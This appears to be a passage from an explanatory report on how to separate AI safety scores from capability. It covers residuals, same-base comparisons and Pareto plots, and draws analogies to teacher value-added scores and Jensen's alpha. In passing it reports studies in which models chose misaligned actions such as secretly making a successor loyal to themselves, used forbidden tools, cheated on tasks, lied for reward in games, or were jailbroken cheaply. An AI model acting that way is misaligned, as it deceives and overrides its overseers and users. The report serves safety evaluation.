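Ministral had both the largest increase in bad behavior and the largest loss of capability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. This is most plausible for hallucination, where a model can fail by forgetting a fact. Incompetence is a poor explanation for Ministral's score of 0.644 on abusive content, since being worse at arithmetic doesn't make a model abusive. The two smaller Gemma 3 models also had nearly identical increases in bad behavior, although only one lost capability. Across all eight models, the changes in bad behavior and capability have a correlation of −0.66, but without Ministral it is only −0.24.

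A flag avoids the need to estimate a slope, but the 5-point cut-off is arbitrary, and a flag doesn't show how much of the change came from lost capability. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method reached less of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture. If so, the model's near-zero result may mean that it was harder to train rather than more robust.

### Changing the pretraining data

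Some safety techniques are applied before there is a finished base model to copy, so testing them requires training several models from scratch. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters to find out whether training on text about AI affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI assistant. Each test situation offered two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model itself.

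The model trained on ordinary web data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding synthetic documents about AIs behaving well, equal to about 1% of the data, lowered it to 9%. The researchers had written those documents to match the test situations, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents.

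All the models then went through identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. The second model's average capability on seven benchmarks was 4 points lower. Because both changes are reported, a reader can check whether capability could explain the result. The adjusted gain is 25 + 4*b*, where *b* is the slope of the safety score on capability, so for any slope between −1 and 1 the gain is between 21 and 29 points.

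Post-training also reversed the effect of adding documents about AIs behaving badly. Before post-training, these documents raised the misalignment rate from 45% to 51%, but afterwards the model trained on them was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Comparing only the base models would have led to the wrong conclusion about which post-trained model was more misaligned.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data with medical text removed, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model. For the largest models, it was about one 7,000th as much when individual tokens had been filtered out, and about one 30th when whole documents had been. Both effects grew with model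 size, and the largest filtered models did no noticeably worse on other subjects.

### How far the results carry

Filtering may not keep working better as models grow. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filters meant to improve the quality of training data and found that those that help at small scale may do worse than no filtering as compute increases. Quality filters have a different purpose from safety filters, but the finding is a reason to test a technique at several model sizes before assuming a trend will continue.

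Most of these experiments also have only one training run per condition, and retraining a model with a different random seed can change its scores. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the difference between one run with a technique and one without has a standard deviation of 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8 points, so a gain of 5 points could be chance. Averaging four runs of each would halve that standard deviation, but Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat their runs because each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Their error bars, like those of Domingues and colleagues, don't include variation between training runs.

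Comparing two versions of the same base model doesn't isolate the effect of one change if the versions differ in several ways. Latif and colleagues compared two branches of OLMo 3, an open model whose developer publishes its intermediate versions. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests on one benchmark, the finished chat branch to 3.9% and the finished reasoning branch to 7.6%. The branches had different training data and objectives, so the comparison can't show that reasoning training alone caused the difference between them.

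Outsiders can rarely run even this comparison on the leading closed models, because companies generally offer only the finished versions. They can sometimes compare settings, such as more or less reasoning, but they depend on whatever the developer publishes to learn the effect of safety training. Researchers with access to the necessary versions may not make the comparison either, and Ren and colleagues doubt that norms such as holding the model constant will last.

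### When safety training changes capability

Post-training usually affects capability as well as safety, so a shared base does not remove the question of whether capability is a mediator. The effect on capability varies greatly between techniques. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), one method of making reasoning models safer cut their accuracy by about 20%, while another cut it by less than 3% on two mathematics tests. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that training on examples of safe reasoning lowered a model's GPQA score from 49.2 to 47.5, whereas a reinforcement learning method left it at 49.7.

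Latif and colleagues tried to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, without losing its mathematical ability. Their method makes many random changes to the weights, moves toward those that produce safer and more helpful answers, and keeps pulling the weights back toward their starting values. It reduced unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, while mathematics accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, or one problem out of 200. Without the pull, 13.8% of responses were unsafe and mathematics accuracy was 91.5%. The versions trained with and without the pull were otherwise the same, so the 3.8-point difference in safety (95% interval 1.6 to 6.1) can be attributed to the pull, at least in this pair of runs.

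A common reinforcement learning method did much worse: 15.2% of its responses were unsafe, and it scored 88.0% on mathematics. But it used 1,000 training prompts instead of 30 and a different number of attempts per prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that the method itself is inferior. The mathematics test also wouldn't detect other drawbacks, such as refusing more harmless requests, which the researchers didn't properly test.

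### Techniques, developers and generations

Comparing versions of the same base model can show that a technique improved safety, but only for the base models and sizes tested. It is weak evidence of which developer's models are safest, since a technique that cuts harmful compliance by 10 points may still leave a model less safe than its rivals.

Comparing developers requires models from several of them. Family intercepts estimate how much safer one developer's models are than another's at equal capability, if the slopes are similar and the capability ranges overlap. The difference reflects everything the developers did, including their choice of data, so it can't be attributed to any particular safety technique.

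The raw change in safety scores from one generation of models to the next gives the total improvement. Scoring the new models against a line fitted to the old ones shows whether they are safer than the earlier trend would predict. Neither comparison identifies the cause, because developers usually change the base model, the data and the safety training together. To measure the safety training's contribution, a developer would have to train a copy of the new base model with the old safety methods.

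## What happened when schools and investors used adjusted scores?

For decades, school districts have used residual scores to compare teachers whose pupils start the year at different levels, and investors have used them to compare funds that take different amounts of risk. In both fields the scores contained some real information, but noise or an arbitrary choice of what to adjust for could also look like skill. Researchers developed tests to distinguish real skill from these effects, and some of these tests would also work for AI safety scores.

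### Value-added scores for teachers

A teacher whose pupils get high test scores may just have been given pupils who were already ahead. Value-added models deal with this by predicting each pupil's score from past scores and background, then crediting the teacher with what is left over. Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, give the basic equation, which in simplified notation is

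*Y*ₜ = *αY*ₜ₋₁ + *βX* + *u* + *e*.

Here *Y*ₜ is the pupil's score this year, *Y*ₜ₋₁ is last year's score, *X* stands for background such as age, poverty and special education, *u* is the teacher's effect, and *e* is everything else about the pupil. One common method fits the equation without *u* and then averages the residuals of each teacher's pupils.

For example, suppose *α* is 0.7, background makes no difference, and scores are in standard deviations from the average. Three pupils who scored −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5 last year have predicted scores of −1.05, −0.70 and −0.35. If they actually score −0.75, −0.60 and −0.15, their residuals are +0.30, +0.10 and +0.20. The teacher's value-added score is the average of these residuals, +0.20, although the class is still half a standard deviation below average.

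In most studies, a teacher one standard deviation above average in value-added raises pupils' scores by 0.10 to 0.30 standard deviations. The best evidence that these differences matter comes from Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, who linked school records to tax records for more than a million children. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (2014) reports that pupils assigned to high value-added teachers in primary school were more likely to attend college, earned more, and were less likely to have children as teenagers. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a class's lifetime income by about $250,000 in present value. An earlier version, *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers* (2011), estimated that one year with a teacher one standard deviation better raises earnings at age 28 by about 1%.

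Many districts went on to use value-added scores in decisions about pay, tenure and dismissal, which worried statisticians. The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) reports that most studies attribute only 1% to 14% of the variability in test scores to teachers. The association stressed that this range reflects differences between teachers and doesn't mean that teachers have little effect. It also warned that the scores have large standard errors even with several years of data, which makes rankings unstable. More data doesn't help if a model systematically undervalues teachers of certain kinds of pupils, because the same error recurs every year.

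### Effects that teachers cannot have

Researchers can check an adjustment with a placebo test, which applies it where the true effect must be zero. If the test finds an effect, something is wrong with the method.

*Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (Rothstein, 2008; final version 2010) tested three common value-added models on data from North Carolina. Teachers can't influence what pupils learned before they taught them, but the models showed large "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on the gains that pupils had made in fourth grade. Rothstein concluded that the models didn't adequately account for how schools assign pupils to teachers.

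Several economists replied that the test itself may be unreliable. For instance, a school might assign pupils to fifth-grade teachers based partly on their fourth-grade scores. Fifth-grade teachers would then appear to affect fourth-grade gains, even if a model of fifth-grade scores corrected for this sorting by controlling for fourth-grade scores.

Other replies tested for bias more directly. As Bitler and colleagues recount, Kane and Staiger randomly assigned teachers to classrooms within Los Angeles schools and found that ordinary value-added estimates generally predicted the experimental results without bias. A larger project replicated this finding. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) used changes in teaching staff as a natural experiment, along with data on parents that the models had left out. It found little bias once the models controlled for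 past scores. Rothstein and Chetty's group still disagreed in 2017 about how much bias remained.

Even an unbiased estimate can be a poor guide to an individual teacher. The American Statistical Association notes that in the few studies with random assignment, teachers' earlier value-added scores generally had correlations below 0.5 with their pupils' later gains.

Bitler and colleagues ran a different placebo test by replacing test scores with height in standard value-added models, using records from more than 360,000 fourth- and fifth-graders in New York City. For fourth-graders, the standard deviation of teacher "effects" was 0.22 for height, compared with 0.29 for mathematics and 0.26 for English. A teacher one standard deviation above average seemed to make pupils about two-thirds of an inch taller. Teachers appeared to account for about 5% of the variance in height (0.22 squared), which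 is well within the range that the American Statistical Association reports for teachers and test scores.

Schools don't seem to have assigned taller or faster-growing pupils to particular teachers. That would have given those teachers tall classes year after year, but the correlation between a teacher's height effects in different years was close to zero. For test scores, the correlation was positive. Luck in which individual pupils a teacher got couldn't explain all of the spread in height effects. When the researchers randomly reassigned pupils to teachers 499 times, the spread was smaller than in the real data. The rest seems to have been random variation that a whole class shared in a particular year, which the simpler models attributed to the teacher.

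Models that used several years of classes to separate lasting effects from yearly ones found no teacher effect on height. In Brookings' *Can a teacher really impact student height?*, the researchers objected to claims that they had discredited all value-added models. Their results were reassuring about the multi-year models common in research, but not about the single-year models that many districts use. However, multi-year models can't detect a real improvement until it has lasted.

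### Shrinking noisy estimates

The usual remedy for noise is shrinkage, which multiplies each teacher's average residual by a number between 0 and 1 and so pulls it toward the overall average of zero. For a class of *n* pupils, the multiplier is

λ = *σ*ᵤ² ÷ (*σ*ᵤ² + *σ*ᵥ² + *σ*ₑ² ÷ *n*),

where *σ*ᵤ is the standard deviation of lasting teacher effects, *σ*ᵥ that of random differences between one teacher's classes, and *σ*ₑ that of differences between pupils in a class. Noisier estimates shrink more.

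Suppose these standard deviations are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.60, and a class of 20 has an average residual of +0.30. The multiplier is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.018) ≈ 0.50, so the best estimate of the teacher's lasting effect is about +0.15. One year of data isn't enough to separate *σ*ᵤ from *σ*ᵥ, so a single-year model counts both as differences between teachers. This raises the multiplier to 0.0625 ÷ 0.0805 ≈ 0.78 and the estimate to +0.23. Teachers don't affect height, so *σ*ᵤ and the correct multiplier are both zero in that case, but a single-year model still produces nonzero estimates of their effects.

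Larger classes reduce only the last term. Even if the class had unlimited pupils, the correct multiplier would be just 0.64, because the teacher would still have taught only one class.

### Jensen's alpha

Investors have a similar problem, because riskier investments tend to earn more on average. A fund may beat the market only because its manager took more risk, which anyone could have done.

The capital asset pricing model, a theory from the 1960s, gives the return to expect at a given level of risk. It measures risk by beta, the slope of a regression of the fund's returns on the market's, with the return on a safe asset such as a government bond subtracted from both. Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, proposed judging managers by the intercept of this regression, now known as Jensen's alpha:

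alpha = *r*fund − [*r*safe + beta × (*r*market − *r*safe)],

where each *r* is an average return. Suppose the safe asset returns 3% a year and the market 10%. A fund with a beta of 1.2 that returns 11% has beaten the market by a point, but its expected return was 3 + 1.2 × 7 = 11.4%, so its alpha is −0.4. A cautious fund with a beta of 0.6 and a return of 8% has an expected return of 7.2% and an alpha of +0.8.

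Jensen calculated alphas for 115 mutual funds, using 10 to 20 years of annual returns for each. After expenses, the average alpha was −1.1% a year, and 76 funds had negative alphas while 39 had positive ones. Only three alphas were significantly positive at the 5% level, fewer than the five or six expected by chance if no manager had skill. Adding back management expenses raised the average to −0.4%, which still gave no sign that managers could pick stocks well enough to cover their trading costs.

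The adjustment helped the funds, because their average beta was only 0.84 and a simple comparison with the market would have been unfair to them. Jensen also pointed out that errors in measuring the market's return make beta too low and alpha too high, much as a noisy capability covariate leaves some capability in a safety residual.

### Roll's critique and the disappearance of skill

Alpha depends on what counts as "the market". Jensen used an index of American stocks, but in theory the market includes every asset people can invest in. Suppose the fund that returned 11% has a beta of 1.1 against a different index that returned 9%. Its expected return is now 3 + 1.1 × 6 = 9.6%, and its alpha is +1.4 instead of −0.4.

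In *A Critique of the Asset Pricing Theory's Tests*, Roll (1977) showed that choosing a good index does not solve this problem. A portfolio is efficient if no other portfolio with the same variance had a higher average return. Roll proved that if the benchmark is efficient over the period studied, every asset's average return exactly equals the return its beta predicts, so all alphas before expenses are zero. Alphas can differ from zero only if the benchmark is inefficient, and Roll questioned what would then justify using it as a benchmark.

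The choice of benchmark can matter even though reasonable benchmarks are highly correlated with one another. Roll discussed a well-known study that had rejected the standard form of the theory. In the same data, he found another possible benchmark that would have supported the theory perfectly, and its correlation with the study's benchmark was 0.895. He couldn't say without more analysis whether it was a realistic portfolio. In *Performance Measurement Doesn't Make Sense*, Ferguson (1980) concluded that someone could get almost any desired set of alphas by choosing the right benchmark.

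Levy and Roll later found, in *The market portfolio may be mean/variance efficient after all*, that slight changes in the estimated returns and risks, well within the margin of error, would make the usual indices efficient. If these indices may be efficient, then by Roll's earlier argument the alphas measured against them may be only estimation error.

Researchers also found that apparent skill shrank when they adjusted for more than one kind of risk. *Hot Hands in Mutual Funds* (1990) reported that growth funds with a high Jensen's alpha in one year tended to do well again the next. Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, tested this on 1,892 funds with a regression that had four covariates: the market, and the extra returns from holding small companies, companies that are cheap relative to their accounting value, and stocks that rose over the past year (momentum).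 Choi and Zhao (2020), in *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, repeated the analysis on later data. These are the alphas, in percent per month, of funds grouped by their return in the previous year:

| Period and group | Market only | Four covariates |
|---|---|---|
| 1963–1993, top tenth | +0.22 | −0.12 |
| 1963–1993, bottom tenth | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| 1994–2018, top tenth | −0.04 | −0.19 |
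| 1994–2018, bottom tenth | −0.26 | −0.16 |

In the earlier period, adding the extra covariates cut the gap between the best and worst funds from 0.67 to 0.29 points a month, and momentum accounted for the largest share of the drop. Carhart concluded that last year's winning funds mostly happened to hold last year's winning stocks, which kept rising for a while. Investors who bought those funds still earned the extra return, whether or not it reflected skill.

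In the later period, even the market-only alpha of the top funds disappeared, so an investor who had relied on the old pattern would have been disappointed. Choi and Zhao attribute the disappearance partly to lower returns from momentum and cheap stocks.

Researchers still debate how much skill fund managers have. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) found that few funds earn enough to cover their costs, but that some managers at the extremes seem unusually good or bad once costs are added back. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) showed that Fama and French's method can miss funds with large true alphas, while a rival method too often detects skill when there is none.

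Berk and van Binsbergen (2013), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, argue that alpha is the wrong measure of a manager's skill because it ignores the size of the fund. A manager who beats the benchmark by 1 percentage point on $1 billion adds $10 million, while one who beats it by 2 points on $100 million adds only $2 million. When they measured skill in dollars, they found large differences between managers that persisted for up to ten years.

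### What carries over to safety scores

Roll's argument has a close parallel in safety regressions, where adding enough capability covariates eventually removes every difference between models. With 26 models, an intercept and 25 covariates fit the data perfectly, so every residual is zero. Useless covariates start to remove real differences long before that point. Five covariates of random numbers would on average account for 5 ÷ 25, or 20%, of the variation in safety scores. If a safety advantage disappears when someone adds a covariate, the advantage may have come from capability, the covariate may have measured part of safety, or the regression may have had too many covariates for the number of models.

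Safety researchers can easily make the same comparison with chance that Jensen made. If they test 40 models for unusually high residuals at the 5% level, about two should pass even if no model is unusually safe for its capability.

Shrinkage would help when comparing developers. Suppose that after adjusting for capability, lasting differences between developers have a standard deviation of 4 points, and models from the same developer vary around its average with a standard deviation of 6. For a developer with *m* models, the multiplier is 16 ÷ (16 + 36 ÷ *m*). If its models' average residual is +6.4, the best estimate of its lasting advantage is about +2.0 with one model and +4.1 with four. Adding questions to the benchmark wouldn't change these estimates much, just as adding pupils to a single class doesn't show how a teacher's other classes would do.

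However, shrinkage could make a dangerous model look ordinary, because it would also move a very bad residual toward the average when a new developer has only one model.

Placebo tests may be the most useful thing to borrow. There are at least three ways to adapt them:

- **An outcome that safety work shouldn't affect.** Researchers could run the same adjustment on a neutral test, such as one on sports facts. If developers' residuals differ about as much on sports as on safety, differences in training data could explain the safety results too.
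- **An effect that comes before its cause.** If a developer adopted a new safety technique in 2026, the technique can't explain high residuals among its 2025 models. High residuals in both years suggest that something else about the developer is responsible. As the replies to Rothstein show, a failed test isn't conclusive, since a developer may have adopted the technique because of its earlier results.
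- **Shuffled labels.** Researchers could randomly reassign models to developers many times and see how large the differences between developers look. With seven developers and 31 models, for example, random labels would account for 6 ÷ 30, or 20%, of the variation on average.

A residual that passes these tests may still not predict anything people care about. Chetty and colleagues could check this for teachers because tax records showed what happened to their pupils. For AI models, the equivalent would be records of harm in actual use. Comparing one safety benchmark with another, as Wang and colleagues did, is a weaker check because neither benchmark measures that harm.

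Attaching rewards to a score can also change what it measures. The American Statistical Association pointed out that the studies supporting value-added scores took place where little depended on them, and that the relationships they found might not hold once teachers' jobs were at stake. Teachers might spend more time on test preparation and less on things that help pupils in the long run. Fund managers can raise their alpha without any skill by selling options that give up the fund's largest gains in return for a payment now. The fund's returns then no longer have a linear relationship with the market's, and part of the payment shows up in the regression as stock-picking skill.

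A developer whose models were ranked by residual could train them on material that resembles the safety benchmark. It could also report a weaker capability result, which would raise its residual wherever safety scores rise with capability. Training on similar material is more likely because developers usually want to look capable, but a regulator that rewarded high residuals would give them a reason to underreport capability.

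### Where the comparison breaks down

Teachers and funds provide far more data than AI models do. In the New York records, the average class had 20 or 21 pupils, and the average teacher had about 40 pupils over two years. Carhart used monthly fund returns over three decades. In a regression across AI models, each model is usually a single data point.

The two methods also use different data. Jensen estimated a separate beta for each fund from that fund's own history. A safety regression uses a slope estimated from other models and assumes that it applies to the one being judged. Testing a single model at several reasoning settings would be closer to Jensen's method, although the settings may affect safety for reasons unrelated to capability.

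Value-added models control for what pupils knew before they met the teacher, so the adjustment can't remove anything the teacher achieved. A capability index usually measures the finished model, so it is more like an end-of-year test, where the teacher may have influenced the scores.

Fairness is another reason to adjust teachers' scores, but it doesn't apply to developers. Teachers generally don't choose how advanced their pupils are, and without an adjustment they would have a reason to avoid schools with struggling pupils. Developers decide how capable to make their models and are responsible for the dangers that come with that choice.

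Investors can ignore the part of a return that comes from risk because they can get it cheaply elsewhere. In the earlier example, someone could have borrowed 20% of their savings at 3% and put both the savings and the loan into an index fund, earning 11.4% at the same beta as the fund that returned 11%. The fund's alpha of −0.4 is the 0.4 percentage points of return that its investors gave up. People who use an AI model, however, have no separate way to get the safety that comes from capability.

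## What does a plot of safety against capability add?

A plot with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis shows both scores for each model, whereas a residual merges them into one number. The plot also lets a reader see whether another model is better on both.

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One model dominates another if it scores at least as well on both safety and capability, and better on at least one of them. The Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, consists of the models that no other model dominates. To find it:

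1. Sort the models from most to least capable. If two are equally capable, put the safer one first.
2. Put the first model on the frontier.
3. Go down the list and add each model that is safer than every model above it. (Models with identical scores on both axes share a place.)

Of the five imaginary models used earlier to illustrate residuals, E is the most capable, so it is on the frontier with a safety score of 75. D is the second most capable and is also on the frontier because its safety score is higher, at 78. C, B and A are not on the frontier because they are both less capable and less safe than D.

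The frontier and the residuals lead to different judgments of two models. B has a positive residual (+3.6), but D and E are both safer and more capable than B, so there is no reason to choose it. E has a negative residual (−3.2), but no other model is more capable, or equally capable and safer.

A model G with a capability of 90 and a safety score of 20 would have a residual of −64.8 from the original line. It would still join the frontier, because no model can dominate the most capable one, however unsafe that model is. A place on the frontier therefore does not show that a model is safe. The safest model is also always on the frontier, however weak it is.

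The frontier also doesn't control for capability. If safety rose perfectly with capability, the most capable model would also be the safest, and it would be the only one on the frontier. If safety fell perfectly with capability, as it nearly does on the WMDP tests of hazardous knowledge, every model would be on the frontier, so being on it wouldn't distinguish one model from another.

### Trade-off plots and the AI-45° Law

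Early plots of this kind mostly showed a trade-off between safety and some kind of performance narrower than general capability. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023) puts agents in text-based adventure games where lying or hurting people can earn points, and compares their rewards with how ethically they behave. Agents trained to maximize reward behaved less ethically than agents that chose actions at random. Simple interventions, such as prompting a language model to act morally, improved agents' behavior but often lowered their reward. Since reward in these games isn't general capability, this trade-off is a separate finding from the benchmark's negative correlation with general capability.

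In 2022, Anthropic researchers plotted harmlessness against helpfulness for models at successive stages of preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between pairs of answers. A model that refuses everything is harmless but useless, so the researchers looked for methods that made models more harmless at the same level of helpfulness.

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-45° Law*, used the same kind of plot to propose how AI should develop. Their "law" is a recommendation that safety and capability improve at the same rate, along a 45° line, with some flexibility. They argue that safety has fallen far behind. They place "red lines" for catastrophic dangers, such as autonomous replication and help with developing weapons, below and to the right of the 45° line, where capability far exceeds safety. "Yellow lines" give earlier warning, and a model that crosses one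 would need more rigorous testing and safeguards. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an assessment of risks from current models, still uses the law as a guide.

The law is hard to apply because the angle depends on the units. The fitted line in the five-model example rises by 0.66 safety points per capability point, or about 33° if both axes have the same scale. Measuring capability in units twice as large would make the angle 53° without changing any of the models. Using standard deviations for both axes doesn't solve this, because the slope of the fitted line then equals the correlation, which can't exceed 1. Safety would appear to lag on every benchmark where the correlation wasn't perfect. Someone first has to decide how much safety a given amount of capability requires, which the 45° line doesn't determine. The red and yellow lines are more practical, since evaluators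 can set a threshold for each danger without measuring an angle.

### Monitoring dashboards

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, inverts the usual Pareto frontier to find the most worrying models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers 15 leading developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a model is on the "Risk Pareto Frontier" if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score.

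In the five-model example, the risk frontier consists of A, C and E, which happen to be the three models with negative residuals. E is on both frontiers because it is the most capable. Adding G would leave G alone on the risk frontier, which describes G much better than the ordinary frontier does. The reversal also suits what Concordia AI measures, since its capability tests include exploiting software vulnerabilities and troubleshooting biological lab protocols, and greater ability at these tasks can make a model more dangerous.

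In the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, reasoning models had far higher capability scores than other models but roughly the same safety scores. On a plot, they sit to the right of the others at about the same height. Most of the models on the risk frontier were reasoning models. Over the previous year, the highest risk index recorded so far for any model had risen by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks, although the risk indices of the GPT and Claude families stayed low.

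The trends have since diverged. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. In August, after the platform's second version launched, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. An index can rise because models became more capable, their safeguards became weaker, or the method changed. Separate capability and safety scores help distinguish the first two causes, but comparisons across versions of the platform need care because the method may differ.

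The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, also has a dashboard with a risk index. When Claude Opus 4.5 was new, the center's AI Safety Newsletter called it the safest frontier model because it had the lowest score on that index. That result is about a year old. A ranking on one index also doesn't show how much capability a user would give up by choosing the safest model.

### What a plot makes visible

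Dominance depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers don't have to choose between fitting a straight line and a curve, and converting percentages to logits or ranks leaves the frontier unchanged. Adding a model can push others off the frontier, but it can't change the comparison between two models already on the plot. Residuals are less stable, and adding one model turned model E's residual from negative to positive.

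A plot also shows when a gain in adjusted safety comes with a loss of capability. The hypothetical technique that raised model D's residual while making it less capable and less safe would move D down and to the left, where its old version would dominate it.

An arrow from each model's position before a change to its position afterwards makes this easy to see. For the safety penalty that Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tested, the arrows would point up and to the left, because harmful compliance and GPQA scores both fell. Readers can then judge whether the gain in safety was worth the loss in capability.

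The Pareto frontier doesn't specify how many safety points a capability point is worth, so it can't rank the models that lie on it. D is 3 points safer than E, and E is 10 points more capable. Someone should therefore prefer E to D only if they value a capability point at more than 0.3 safety points. To prefer G to E, they would have to value it at more than 5.5 safety points.

### Lucky scores and error bars

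Noise affects the frontier more than it affects an average, because the frontier consists of the highest scores. Suppose ten models have the same capability and the same true safety of 70, and each measured safety score has a standard error of 3 points. Only the model with the highest measured score will be on the frontier, and on average that score will be about 74.6. A model can therefore reach the frontier by luck alone, and the more models a dashboard covers, the more the top score is likely to overstate true safety.

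Error bars on both axes help, but readers may struggle to tell from them which models belong on the frontier. A more direct method is to resample the items in both benchmarks many times and report how often each model is on the frontier. If D's and E's safety scores each have a standard error of 2 points, and E is certainly the more capable, D would be on the frontier in about 86% of resamples and E in all of them.

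Error bars can't show how much a result depends on the design of the test. In PropensityBench, by Sehwag and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini used a forbidden tool in 15.8% of scenarios and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B in 22.9%, with standard deviations across three runs of 0.4 and 1.2 points. When the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names, but still warned the models about the consequences of using them, the rates rose to 59.3% and 48.5%. If o4-mini is the more capable model, it dominates Qwen with the original names but not with the new ones.

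### Which safety tests go into the average

Most plots have room for only one safety score, so somebody has to decide how to combine different kinds of safety. HearsayBench, in which Iranmanesh and colleagues tested advice to people in constrained circumstances, shows how much this can matter. It has separate scores for avoiding physical harm, such as injury or arrest, and social harm, such as punishment by the user's family or employer. These are the results for four of its 15 models, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is better:

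| Model | Overall quality | Physical safety | Social safety | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.39 | 3.48 | 2.68 | 3.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.99 | 2.99 | 2.73 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.95 | 3.08 | 2.74 | 2.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.60 | 3.05 | 3.07 | 3.06 |

If the plot uses overall quality instead of general capability, GPT-6.1 Sol dominates all 14 other models on average safety, although it beats Kimi K2.6 by only 0.02 points. On social safety, all four models in the table are on the frontier. The average weights physical and social safety equally. If physical safety had a weight below about 48%, Kimi would also be on the frontier for the combined score.

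Even tests of the same behavior can give very different results. In Concordia AI's 2025 report, 40% of models refused more than 80% of harmful biology requests on the SciKnowEval benchmark, but only 15% did so on SOSBench-Bio. An average would also have hidden the difference Concordia AI later found between misuse safeguards and loss-of-control safety.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, avoids the problem by reporting each test separately. In its November 2026 reports, a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini 4 Neon also has separate figures for biological weapons (6.2%) and for how often it cheated on ordinary tasks (8.0%).

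The drawback of keeping the tests separate is that each extra axis makes dominance rarer. For 20 models with unrelated scores, the frontier contains 3.6 models on average with two axes and 7.3 with three. With many safety tests, nearly every model will be best at some combination of them, so the frontier will rule out very few.

### Slices and safety floors

Readers can compare similarly capable models by looking at a vertical slice of the plot. On HearsayBench, four models have overall quality scores between 3.44 and 3.60, but their average safety scores range from 2.80 for Gemini 3 Flash to 3.06 for Kimi K2.6. The trend across all 15 models predicts a safety difference of only about 0.08 across that quality range, so quality explains little of the 0.26 gap.

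A slice has to be narrow for this to work. With a slope of 0.66, two models in a slice 20 capability points wide could differ by 13 safety points because of the trend alone. But a narrow slice may contain only one or two models, especially at the top of the capability range. And like a residual, a slice can't show why one model is safer than another.

A minimum safety threshold is needed to remove G, the highly capable and very unsafe model, because slices and error bars would leave it in. A threshold of 50, applied before the frontier is calculated, would exclude G and leave D and E. The threshold should apply to each important test separately, because a model that scores 95 on four tests and 20 on a fifth still averages 80.

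*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, proposes a floor called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Gemini 3.1 Pro is on the HearsayBench frontier for social safety, so a good position on one plot doesn't guarantee adequate safeguards in other areas.

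FAR.AI built its minimum standard entirely from defenses that developers already use, so a company can't easily argue that it is unattainable. But a standard based on current practice can only show which developers have fallen behind, not whether the leading developers' safeguards are good enough for their models' capabilities.

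## Can a scoring rule keep capability out of a safety score?

Residuals, same-base comparisons and plots only help if people use them. Researchers drifted away from relative corruption error, for example. Ren and colleagues argued in 2024 that optional methods like these are weak protection against safetywashing. Developers are under pressure to raise their scores on popular benchmarks, and the easiest way to do that is often to make the model more capable.

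Norms of controlling for capability sometimes last. For example, researchers who study how well models recognize inputs unlike their training data commonly use the same model when they compare methods. But Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the benchmark itself.

### Two ways to score calibration

Their clearest example is calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence, and so on for other levels. A common measure is the Brier score:

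Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)²,

where *c* is the model's confidence in its answer, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

Now group the answers by stated confidence, and let *p* be the share of right answers in each group. Within a group, *y* varies around *p* with variance *p*(1 − *p*), and *c* misses *p* by a fixed amount. The score therefore splits into two parts:

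Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*).

The first part is the squared calibration error, and its square root is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. The second is the refinement term, which is small when the answers in each group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Three imaginary models show how the parts can diverge:

| Model | Right answers | Stated confidence | Squared calibration error | Refinement term | Brier score |
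|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
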